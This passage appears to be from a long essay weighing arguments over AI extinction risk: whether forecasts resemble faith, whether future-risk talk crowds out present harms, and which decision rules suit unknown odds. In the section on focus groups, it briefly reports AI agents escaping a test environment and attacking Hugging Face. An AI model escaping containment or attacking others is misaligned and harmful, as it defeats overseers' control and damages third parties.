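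Experts may also be speaking outside their expertise. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects that journalists trusted the warnings of Anthropic researchers because they build the technology. He has a point, since someone can be very good at training a language model and have no special skill at predicting the fate of humanity. Ball writes that the real counter-argument concerns how the industry has framed the debate, not the probabilities. Misleading framing is a reason to give the experts' warnings less weight, but his title's claim that AI won't kill us all needs separate arguments about what the machines will be able to do.

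### The doubters' motives

The same rule applies to people who say superintelligence isn't coming. Suppose Maria starts out giving the prediction a 50% chance, then hears doubters whose testimony is four times as likely if the prediction is false as if it is true. The table compares this with the earlier example.

| Likelihood ratio in favour of what the experts say | Maria starts at 20% and hears believers | Maria starts at 50% and hears doubters |
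|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 40% |
| 1 (worthless) | 20% | 50% |

Discrediting the doubters can bring her back to 50% but can't take her any higher.

Some doubters have money at stake. A company that sells AI has reason to call it harmless, and Mensch's company has reason to call talk of AGI a distraction. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei has warned that leaders of AI companies will be tempted to play down the risks and hide alarming test results, because the technology could earn trillions of dollars a year.

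Reputation can also make it harder to change one's mind. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, writes that he has always thought predictions of imminent AGI were badly wrong. Someone who has argued this in public for years would be embarrassed to give it up, just as Yudkowsky would be embarrassed to announce that there had never been much danger.

Disbelief is also comfortable, though that doesn't show that disbelievers are mistaken. Steven, the safety researcher who replied to Newport's article, remarked that anybody who really expected superintelligence might come within twenty years would make it a huge part of how they thought about their life. Disbelievers can go on planning for retirement as before.

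Critics sometimes confuse the effects of a belief with the motives of the people who express it. Marcus argues that warnings of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity, but he thinks most of the people who issued them meant well. The technology critic Paris Marx goes further, treating stories of an AI apocalypse as attempts to hype the companies' products. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, disagrees with Marx and presumes that the researchers mean what they say, but sensibly treats whether they are right as a separate question and declines to judge it.

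### Telling a faith from a forecast

A forecaster, unlike someone who believes on faith, should be willing to give dates, say what would change her mind, and revise her view when she turns out to be wrong.

An exact date alone proves little about a prediction. The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites put doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published the prediction in *Science*, with an equation, but it still failed. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked the day with a conference in Vienna. Recht warns that computer charts and simulations give predictions of doom an "illusory objectivity".

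Many of the AI predictions that come with dates are also hard to refute. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that problems with misaligned AI would end normal life within a year at "maybe 20%". If the year passes quietly, he can fairly say that he thought this 80% likely. A doubter who put the risk near zero would have thought a quiet year almost certain, so one such year should lower our confidence in Shlegeris's view only slightly. If he made the same forecast ten years running and nothing happened, the chance of that by his own figures would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and we could reasonably start to ignore his forecasts.

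Claims about earlier steps are easier to check. Wennerberg reports that the AI Futures Project expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher", able to match an AI company's employees, in 2027. By 2028 outsiders should have a fair idea whether this has happened. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one to two years away, or "considerably further out". That qualification is honest, but it makes his claim almost impossible to refute.

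Few people on either side say in advance what would change their minds. Amodei rightly writes that any search for evidence of danger must also be able to find evidence of its absence, but he doesn't specify what that evidence would look like. Newport says he will start worrying once somebody convinces him that superintelligence is close, but he alone decides when that condition has been met.

### When a prophecy fails

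Much of what people think they know about failed predictions comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens were sending her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined her group posing as believers. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that humanity had won a reprieve.

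According to the book, the followers had done little to win converts before that night but tried eagerly afterwards. Festinger explained such behaviour by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with the facts. Persuading others to agree is one way to relieve it.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. He found that the group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's closest followers, had written to editors about the flood, and a magazine had printed his letters. The group had also planned a book of Martin's teachings.

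The psychologists had also helped produce the behaviour they described. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He then came back and said his doubts had gone. After that, she brightened and wrote the message about the reprieve. One of the paid observers faked messages from aliens.

The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue. Kelly adds that later researchers who studied other religious groups after failed prophecies generally did not find the burst of recruiting that Festinger's theory predicts.

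Kelly's case against the researchers' conduct is strong, but his claim that the group stopped believing is less secure. Laughead told the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds like an attempt to rescue the prophecy. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs afterwards, and he doubts that flaws in one study undermine the whole theory of cognitive dissonance. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on a rationalist forum, a commenter suspected Kelly of exaggerating the discrepancy but admitted to having read neither the book nor the documents.

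Kelly and Gulyas disagree partly about what it means to give up a belief. Martin stopped believing in the flood but still believed in the aliens. An AI forecaster whose date passes can likewise give up the date and still expect superintelligence. That is reasonable if the date was only a guess about how fast AI would progress, but suspicious if her confidence never falls however many dates pass.

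### Who has changed their mind about AI

Yudkowsky went from hoping for superintelligence to fearing it, but he still expected it to come. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, judging by the words "After All" in the title of its November 2026 update. Amodei writes that he has grown more confident that AI will surpass humans across the board, but that some uncertainty remains.

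Horgan has only partly changed his mind. In 2008 he debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit as the token sceptic, and called the Singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy. He now admits that ChatGPT surprised him, and he takes the subject seriously because it influences politics. But he stands by his 2008 verdict, arguing that scientists have since made no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness. The lack of medical progress was part of his original case, but it has little bearing on how capable computers can become. A believer who defended a failed forecast this way would look evasive.

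Observers can also disagree about whether a change of mind is a sign of fervour. Newport says that after ChatGPT appeared, rationalists went from asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived to asking what would happen *when* it did. He attributes this to their longing to be proved right. But ChatGPT was evidence that AI was advancing faster than most people had expected, and it surprised Horgan, who had no such longing. Newport also made a testable claim, that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations. That claim appears out of date, given Anthropic's figures for the work that Claude now leads.

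Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". In his best example, Mock argues that they failed to foresee how officials would behave after hearing that AI would decide the course of history. If he is right, the doomers are poor judges of governments, which matters for the policies they recommend, but they could still be right about AI.

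### Replies from the accused

Eden objects that critics who use words such as "cultish" imply that there is nothing to argue about instead of answering the argument. An American think tank, for instance, called Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden also complains that critics attack film plots in which machines hate people, although nearly all careful writers on the subject reject that idea and worry about machines that are indifferent to us. Yet he and his co-editors printed the charge of fideism, followed by a short rebuttal. Critics can evidently accuse believers of relying on religious faith without shutting down the debate, provided they give reasons.

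Steven answered Newport's complaint that people treat superintelligence as "an article of faith" by arguing that brains work by algorithms that engineers might one day run faster and on a larger scale. He added that many people are trying to build such machines, and that even some prominent critics of language models think they could succeed within twenty years. He put the chance at about 50% and said that reasonable people could choose 20% or 80%, which is more disagreement than most articles of faith allow. Another reader replied that the brain may be extremely hard to copy even if it is purely physical, and that experts had been too hopeful about self-driving cars.

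Amodei himself accuses some people who share his concern about AI risks of treating the subject like a religion. His essay warns against "doomerism", which he defines as both the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In a footnote he calls prophecies of salvation just as unhelpful as prophecies of doom.

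This is awkward for Amodei as a complaint about language, because in the same essay he calls AI a "rite of passage" and writes that our survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul". His criticism of the doomers' reasoning is more persuasive. They argue that training AI systems on many different goals will inevitably teach them to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Amodei replies that they mistake a vague argument about incentives, with many hidden assumptions, for proof. He still thinks the danger is real, because AI systems behave unpredictably and are hard to control.

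The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Amodei of attacking anyone who speaks too plainly so that he can look like the sensible middle. Somebody who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can hardly say so without sounding like a prophet. Wennerberg makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Hubinger mentioned the possible end of humanity as though it were trivia and Shlegeris buried it under dry qualifications. He thinks the protest group Stop AI at least makes its point clearly, with posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL". But the posters express a certainty that neither researcher claims.

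## Tests of whether future risks distract from present harms

A sincere and well-argued warning can still do harm if it takes attention from something more urgent. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, *The Washington Post* made a similar argument a week later, quoting critics who said that claims about AI catastrophe sounded more like religion than research, and that the people making them obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. The second complaint is about cause and effect, so researchers can test it without first settling whether superintelligence is coming.

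### What counts as crowding out

Future AI risks crowd out near-term ones if they take attention or money that near-term risks would otherwise have received. We can write the rate of crowding out as

(N₀ − N) / F

where N is what near-term risks receive, N₀ is what they would have received without the extra interest in future risks, and F is the size of that extra interest. At a rate of 1, all the extra attention or money for future risks comes from near-term ones, and at 0 none of it does. A negative rate means that interest in future risks brings near-term ones more attention too.

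Nobody can observe N₀, so people often compare shares instead, which can mislead. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles on present AI harms and 10 on extinction in one year, then 200 on present harms and 300 on extinction the next. The share on present harms falls from 91% to 40%, although their number has doubled. If the newspaper would have printed 200 articles on present harms without the extra extinction coverage, there was no crowding out. If it would have printed 350, the 290 extra articles on extinction displaced 150 on present harms, a rate of about a half.

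Growing attention to present harms doesn't settle whether future risks distract from them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the argument that talk of extinction causes hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. ChatGPT probably increased interest in present harms too, so they could have gained attention every year since 2022 even if future risks were taking some of it.

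The claim that future risks distract from present harms has four versions, about public concern, media coverage, research money and legislation. A result about one version doesn't settle the others, because people can worry about two dangers at once, but a front page has one lead story and a parliament has limited time.

### Public concern

The best evidence concerns what ordinary people worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

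In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style similar across groups.

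Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI could cause each outcome ("capability"), how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted P |
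|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance. The adjusted P value corrects for this, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. If existential headlines distracted people from immediate risks, the six differences for those risks should be negative. Five are positive, though only one of those is significant.

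The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the threshold. The third experiment did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published P value gives the third experiment a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement per category, whereas participants in the third rated all the statements. Either difference might have affected the results, so a small distraction effect in some settings remains possible.

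The control group read nothing, so comparisons with it show only the effect of reading about extinction in addition to one's usual news. Critics also fear that an article about extinction will replace one about biased software. Testing that would mean comparing the existential group with the group that read about immediate harms. Ratings also don't make participants choose between risks, because they can give every risk a 9. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank outcomes by impact, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

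They measured reactions to a single reading of five headlines. Years of alarming coverage could have a different effect, and the same headlines could affect politicians, editors or funders differently. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

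Surveys from 2026 suggest that worry about extinction takes up little political attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Of all voters, 25% expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction gave AI priority, hardly more than among other voters.

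Concern about nearer problems has persisted through three years of warnings about extinction. A survey of 1,330 Americans by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed respondents worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, and 49% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area. Each figure comes from a single point in time, so they can't show whether people would have worried more without the warnings.

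A survey taken before and after a Harvard event measured the audience's views on existential risk from AI but not on present harms, so it can't show whether concern about existential risk replaced concern about present harms. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk among 89 people rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The survey had no control group, and one of its two authors was the evening's speaker, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI.

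The evidence counts against the idea that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms, at least among Americans and Britons who read about it briefly. The effect of long exposure is untested. Researchers could measure it by following the same people for several years and recording what they read and what worries them.

### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners need to know what will make people sign a petition or call a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

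In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes.

This shows that warnings about extinction persuade fewer people to say they would act. It does not show that such warnings reduce anybody's concern about jobs, because there was no comparison group that saw no messages, and in a forced choice one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Focus groups also complicated the result for jobs, since people cared a great deal about them but rarely connected the danger with politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

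Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and a firm called Blue State. They take existential risk seriously and want the public to demand regulation. They plan to win support for audits, safety testing and liability rules by talking about everyday harms, then use the same rules against catastrophic risks. They had already reached this view from earlier surveys and describe the message test as validating it, so a test by people with no strategy to defend would be more convincing. They also admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for their explanation that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced.

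People's behaviour seems to support the same conclusion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, held in London in February 2026, while the petition collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching through London, and this petition asked for something a local authority could grant, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in concern.

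A present harm can make a future one more believable. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research firm Engagious was testing campaign messages on focus groups of liberals and conservatives at the time. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, cited in the first-round script, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second-round script described the attack instead, and participants took catastrophic risks far more seriously.

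Between rounds, Engagious also replaced the script's claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Since it did not assign people to the two scripts at random, nobody can tell how much the attack itself contributed. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the two kinds of concern did not seem to compete for their support.

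### Media coverage

Media coverage is a more plausible place for crowding out, because an editor who runs one story has to leave out another. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines as evidence that alarming coverage of AI often raises existential themes. But the presence of extinction stories doesn't show what they displaced. To find out, researchers would have to count articles on both kinds of risk over several years and estimate how many more on present harms would have appeared without the extinction stories.

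Google searches are an imperfect substitute for data on press coverage because they show what readers look for, not what editors print. In late 2023 an online analyst used searches since January 2022 to estimate whether interest in existential risk had reduced interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations. His model controlled for general interest in AI, the most obvious shared cause. He works in AI governance and sympathises more with people who worry about existential risk. The table shows the change in searches for each item associated with a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk.

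| Search topic | Change, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |

For most of the other topics, the interval included zero. The analyst concluded that copyright was the only present harm that might have lost attention. His figures also show a small loss for "AI ethics", although searches for it were higher after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than before.

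The increases are also hard to interpret. When journalists write about extinction, they often quote someone who disagrees, and readers may look that person up. More searches for Bender could mean that people were following the dispute, rather than becoming more interested in the harms she writes about. The model also assumes that nothing else affected both sides of the comparison, which its author admitted was untrue. A news event such as a Senate hearing could raise interest in several risks on the same day.

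Search data from later years suggest that present harms can draw attention to future ones. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk, but hardly changed during the international AI safety summit that November. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a far larger rise in searches about suicides linked to chatbots, after news of a 16-year-old's death. Searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero, rose at the same time.

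These data give no clear sign of crowding out, but they can't rule it out. The claim remains untested for media coverage, because the evidence is about readers, not editors' choices.

### Research money

Funding for work on existential risk takes money from work on present harms only if both could have drawn on the same budget. Bankman-Fried gave money to groups concerned with existential risk because he shared their outlook, and he might never have funded a study of biased hiring software. The donors who support such studies may be equally uninterested in superintelligence.

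Grants from two large American foundations show what happened to the funding of some well-known organisations that work on present harms, including the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias in AI systems, and DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded.

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years |
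| Ford Foundation to DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years | $0.35 million over 2 years |

The League's grant rose almost fourfold, from $0.11 million to $0.44 million a year, though the League had also received about $0.2 million from Ford in both 2019 and 2020. DAIR's grant rose from $0.33 million to $0.55 million a year. Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after that spring's warnings about extinction. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms.

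These figures refute the prediction that such organisations would quickly lose their funding. Crowding out may still have occurred, because general interest in AI was rising and the grants might have been larger without the attention to future risks. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may date from before the spring. Three recipients are too few to represent a whole field, and the sums don't include university or government research budgets, where both kinds of work are more likely to compete.

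Counting papers has similar limits. The 81 peer-reviewed papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed hardly suggest that existential risk had taken over academic research by September 2024. But their search would have missed technical work on AI safety that never mentions extinction, and they did not count papers on present harms for comparison. O'Sullivan also has not shown what young researchers who choose topics that attract grants would otherwise have studied.

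No one has tested whether funding for research on existential risk crowds out funding for research on present harms. Researchers could examine applications to one funder before and after it opened a programme on existential risk. If grants for work on present harms fell there but not at similar funders without such a programme, that would be good evidence of crowding out.

### Legislation

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though its committee would not rule out catastrophe. The article adds that wealthy countries'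 fear of extinction can hide actual suffering in the global South. None of the experiments or polls described here sampled people there.

American policymakers still addressed present harms in 2023, contrary to what Buolamwini had feared. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and interference in elections. But ChatGPT had made politicians interested in AI generally, so they might have done even more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. The bills are also weak evidence, because introducing a bill takes much less of a legislature's time than passing one.

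The AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 fits the critics' claim better. Three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to the other harms. That division of labour was reasonable if those processes got the time and staff they needed, but if ministers and officials neglected them to prepare for the summit, it took attention away from those harms.

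Voters don't seem to force politicians to choose between addressing future risks and present harms. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, messages about existential risk increased support for regulating AI, and hopeful messages did so more than frightening ones. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled 1,007 likely American voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It found that 73% preferred data centres with safeguards against extreme risks and protections for workers, while 6% preferred unregulated ones. Because the poll offered these protections as a package, it can't show which one voters would choose if they could have only one.

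Narayanan is sceptical of extinction forecasts, but after Hoes and Gilardi published their study, he wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had abandoned it more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy. He thought neither feared effect had occurred, because since the 2023 order people concerned with AI safety and people concerned with AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

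The claim that talk of extinction stops governments from acting on present harms is hard to maintain after 2023, but a subtler version remains untested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave well-documented harms less visible, and notes that the headline experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, expertise and regulatory attention. For example, a regulator with ten AI specialists might assign eight to the most powerful models and two to hiring software and welfare decisions. The law would still cover both areas, so the difference would not appear in its text.

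## How to set priorities without knowing the odds

A regulator with ten AI specialists has to decide what they will work on, even if nobody can tell her how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such decisions. These rules can lead to different choices on the same facts, so an agnostic still has to choose a rule.

### Expected value and an invented example

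The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of 5 lives, so by this rule it is better than saving 4 for certain.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this a principled way to use probabilities, but observe that people often do something vaguer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. A 15% chance of extinction amounts to about 1.2 billion expected deaths.

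The rule also requires an estimate of how bad the catastrophe would be and how far a given programme would reduce its probability. Suppose that superintelligence has a probability p of causing a catastrophe if nobody pays to prevent it, and that the catastrophe counts as 4,000 units of harm. An agnostic minister thinks p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, the estimates of the sceptical and concerned groups that Lohn compared. She can afford one of three programmes:

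- **A** deals only with present harms and averts 10 units, whatever p is.
- **B** deals only with superintelligence. It cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, so it averts 4,000 × p/10, or 400p.
- **C** serves both purposes, for example by investigating accidents with all kinds of AI systems. It averts 7 units of present harm and cuts the probability of catastrophe by a twentieth, so it averts 7 + 200p.

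| p | A | B | C | Best programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.4 | 7.2 | A |
| 1.58% | 10 | 6.3 | 10.2 | C |
| 12.55% | 10 | 50.2 | 32.1 | B |
| 25% | 10 | 100 | 57 | B |

A is best if p is below 1.5%, C if it is between 1.5% and 3.5%, and B if it is higher. These thresholds depend on invented numbers, and B's effectiveness is at least as uncertain as p. If B cut the probability of catastrophe by only a hundredth, it would avert 40p, so it would do no more good than A even if p were 25%.

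*Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, by the economist Manski, describes the same difficulty in its simplest form. If one action is better in one possible world and a second action is better in another, someone who doesn't know which world is real can't know which action is best. Analysts often avoid the problem by making a strong assumption they can't support, as a minister does when she puts 5% in her spreadsheet because she has to enter a number. Manski calls this "incredible certitude".

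### How much agnosticism settles

The minister can sometimes rank two options even if she has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on an online forum, explains a rule called maximality. Under this rule, she prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher for every probability in her range. She may choose any option unless she prefers another option to it.

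This rules out some choices. If she split her budget equally between A and B, and each half did half the good, she would avert 5 + 200p units. C averts two units more than that whatever p is, so she should not choose the split. But she can't rule out A, B or C, because each is better than the other two for some values of p in her range.

Being undecided in this way is different from thinking the programmes equally good. If she thought A and B exactly equal, improving A from 10 units to 11 would make her prefer A. But her range for B runs from 0.4 to 100 units averted, so the same improvement leaves her undecided. Agnosticism alone therefore supports neither "present harms first" nor "superintelligence first", and anyone who draws either conclusion from it has added another rule.

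### Four rules and three answers

The table shows what happens when the minister adds each of four common rules. The first three rows give units of harm averted, so higher is better, and the last gives regret, so lower is better.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst case | 10 | 0.4 | 7.2 | A |
| Expected value at the geometric mean of the range | 10 | 6.3 | 10.2 | C |
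| Expected value at the arithmetic mean of the range | 10 | 50.2 | 32.1 | B |
| Smallest greatest regret | 90 | 9.6 | 43 | B |

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule its standard form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. A decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every probability distribution she considers possible, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions chooses as if by this rule. The main condition is an aversion to uncertainty, meaning that if she likes two options equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much, since each may protect her against the other's failure.

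Many people seem to dislike unknown odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue can justify both choices, because the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. Worst-case reasoning justifies both, because red has a chance of exactly 1/3 while blue could have none, and "not red" has a chance of exactly 2/3 while "not blue" could have as little as 1/3.

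The minister chooses A by this rule only because the table scores each programme by the harm it averts. B's worst case is then that p is very low and the money achieves almost nothing. But she might care more about how much harm is left in the world. The worst case is then p = 25%, which gives the catastrophe an expected harm of 1,000 units. A reduces the total harm by 10 units, C by 57 and B by 100, so she would now choose B by the same rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler rank options by the outcomes that people end up with, which is closer to this second reading. A cautious person can therefore put either kind of risk first, depending on whether she worries more about wasting money or about how much harm remains.

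The geometric mean of the two ends of the range is √(0.001 × 0.25), or about 1.6%. Its supporters point out that the sceptics' estimate barely affects the arithmetic mean. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 12.55% to 12.5%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, similarly argues that means are misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He also estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but the match is a coincidence.

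The **arithmetic mean** of the two ends, half their sum, is 12.55%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this kind of averaging for someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea whom to trust. It recommends the arithmetic mean, 5.5%, over the roughly 3.2% given by a method closely related to the geometric mean.

This argument is the better one for spending decisions. B averts 0.4 units at one end of the range and 100 at the other. If both ends are equally likely to be right, it averts 50.2 on average, which is the arithmetic mean. The weakness is the assumption that they are equally likely, since an agnostic has no particular reason to give the concerned group half her confidence. She might instead spread it so that p is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. Half her confidence is then on values below 1.6%, but the average value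 of p is about 4.5%, at which B averts 18 units, C 16 and A 10. A minister who wants to avert as much harm as possible on average still has to use the mean, even though Bates is right that it isn't typical.

**The greatest regret.** A programme's regret is how much less it averts than the best programme would have. If p is 25%, B averts 100 units, so choosing A means a regret of 90 and choosing C a regret of 43. If p is 0.1%, choosing B means a regret of 9.6. B has the smallest maximum regret, so a minister who wants to minimise her greatest regret chooses it. Van der Ploeg (2017), in slides on carbon prices, credits the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage and labels it "Better Safe than Sorry". Manski uses it in most of his work on public policy, and *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* applies it to cuts in greenhouse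 gases.

The result depends heavily on the top of the range. If the minister considered nothing above 8% possible, C's greatest regret would be the smallest. Adding an option can also change her choice, even if she rejects that option. Suppose a fourth programme, D, speeds up the use of AI in hospitals. It averts 60 units if p is 0.1% but none if p is 25%, because faster development then does as much damage as good. D's greatest regret is 100, so the minister rejects it. But the regret from choosing B at 0.1% is now 59.6, while C's greatest regret is only 52.8, so she switches from B to C. Many people find this irrational, but others think it reasonable to mind missing a better opportunity.

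If she can divide the money, she can do slightly better than by funding any single programme. Without D, giving about four-fifths to B and one-fifth to C lowers her greatest regret from 9.6 to 8.3. Manski argues more generally that diversification can benefit society when nobody knows which treatment works.

No proof shows which of these rules is correct. Manski notes that theorists derive such rules from conditions on consistent choice, and that people can only judge for themselves whether the conditions are reasonable. Savage himself proved a theorem supporting expected value. A minister who says "decision theory" requires her to fund A, or to fund B, should therefore say which rule she used and what range she started from.

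### Reasons to put present harms first

Supporters of programmes like A often appeal to certainty. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that we should attend to harms we can observe today and dismiss long-range forecasts that have low confidence scores. But a minister who ignores p and funds A is still acting as if she knew that p was below 1.5%, and the evidence for that is no better than the evidence for 10%. People can also easily confuse certainty about a harm with certainty about a remedy. Software has certainly treated some job applicants unfairly, but a law requiring audits might not stop it.

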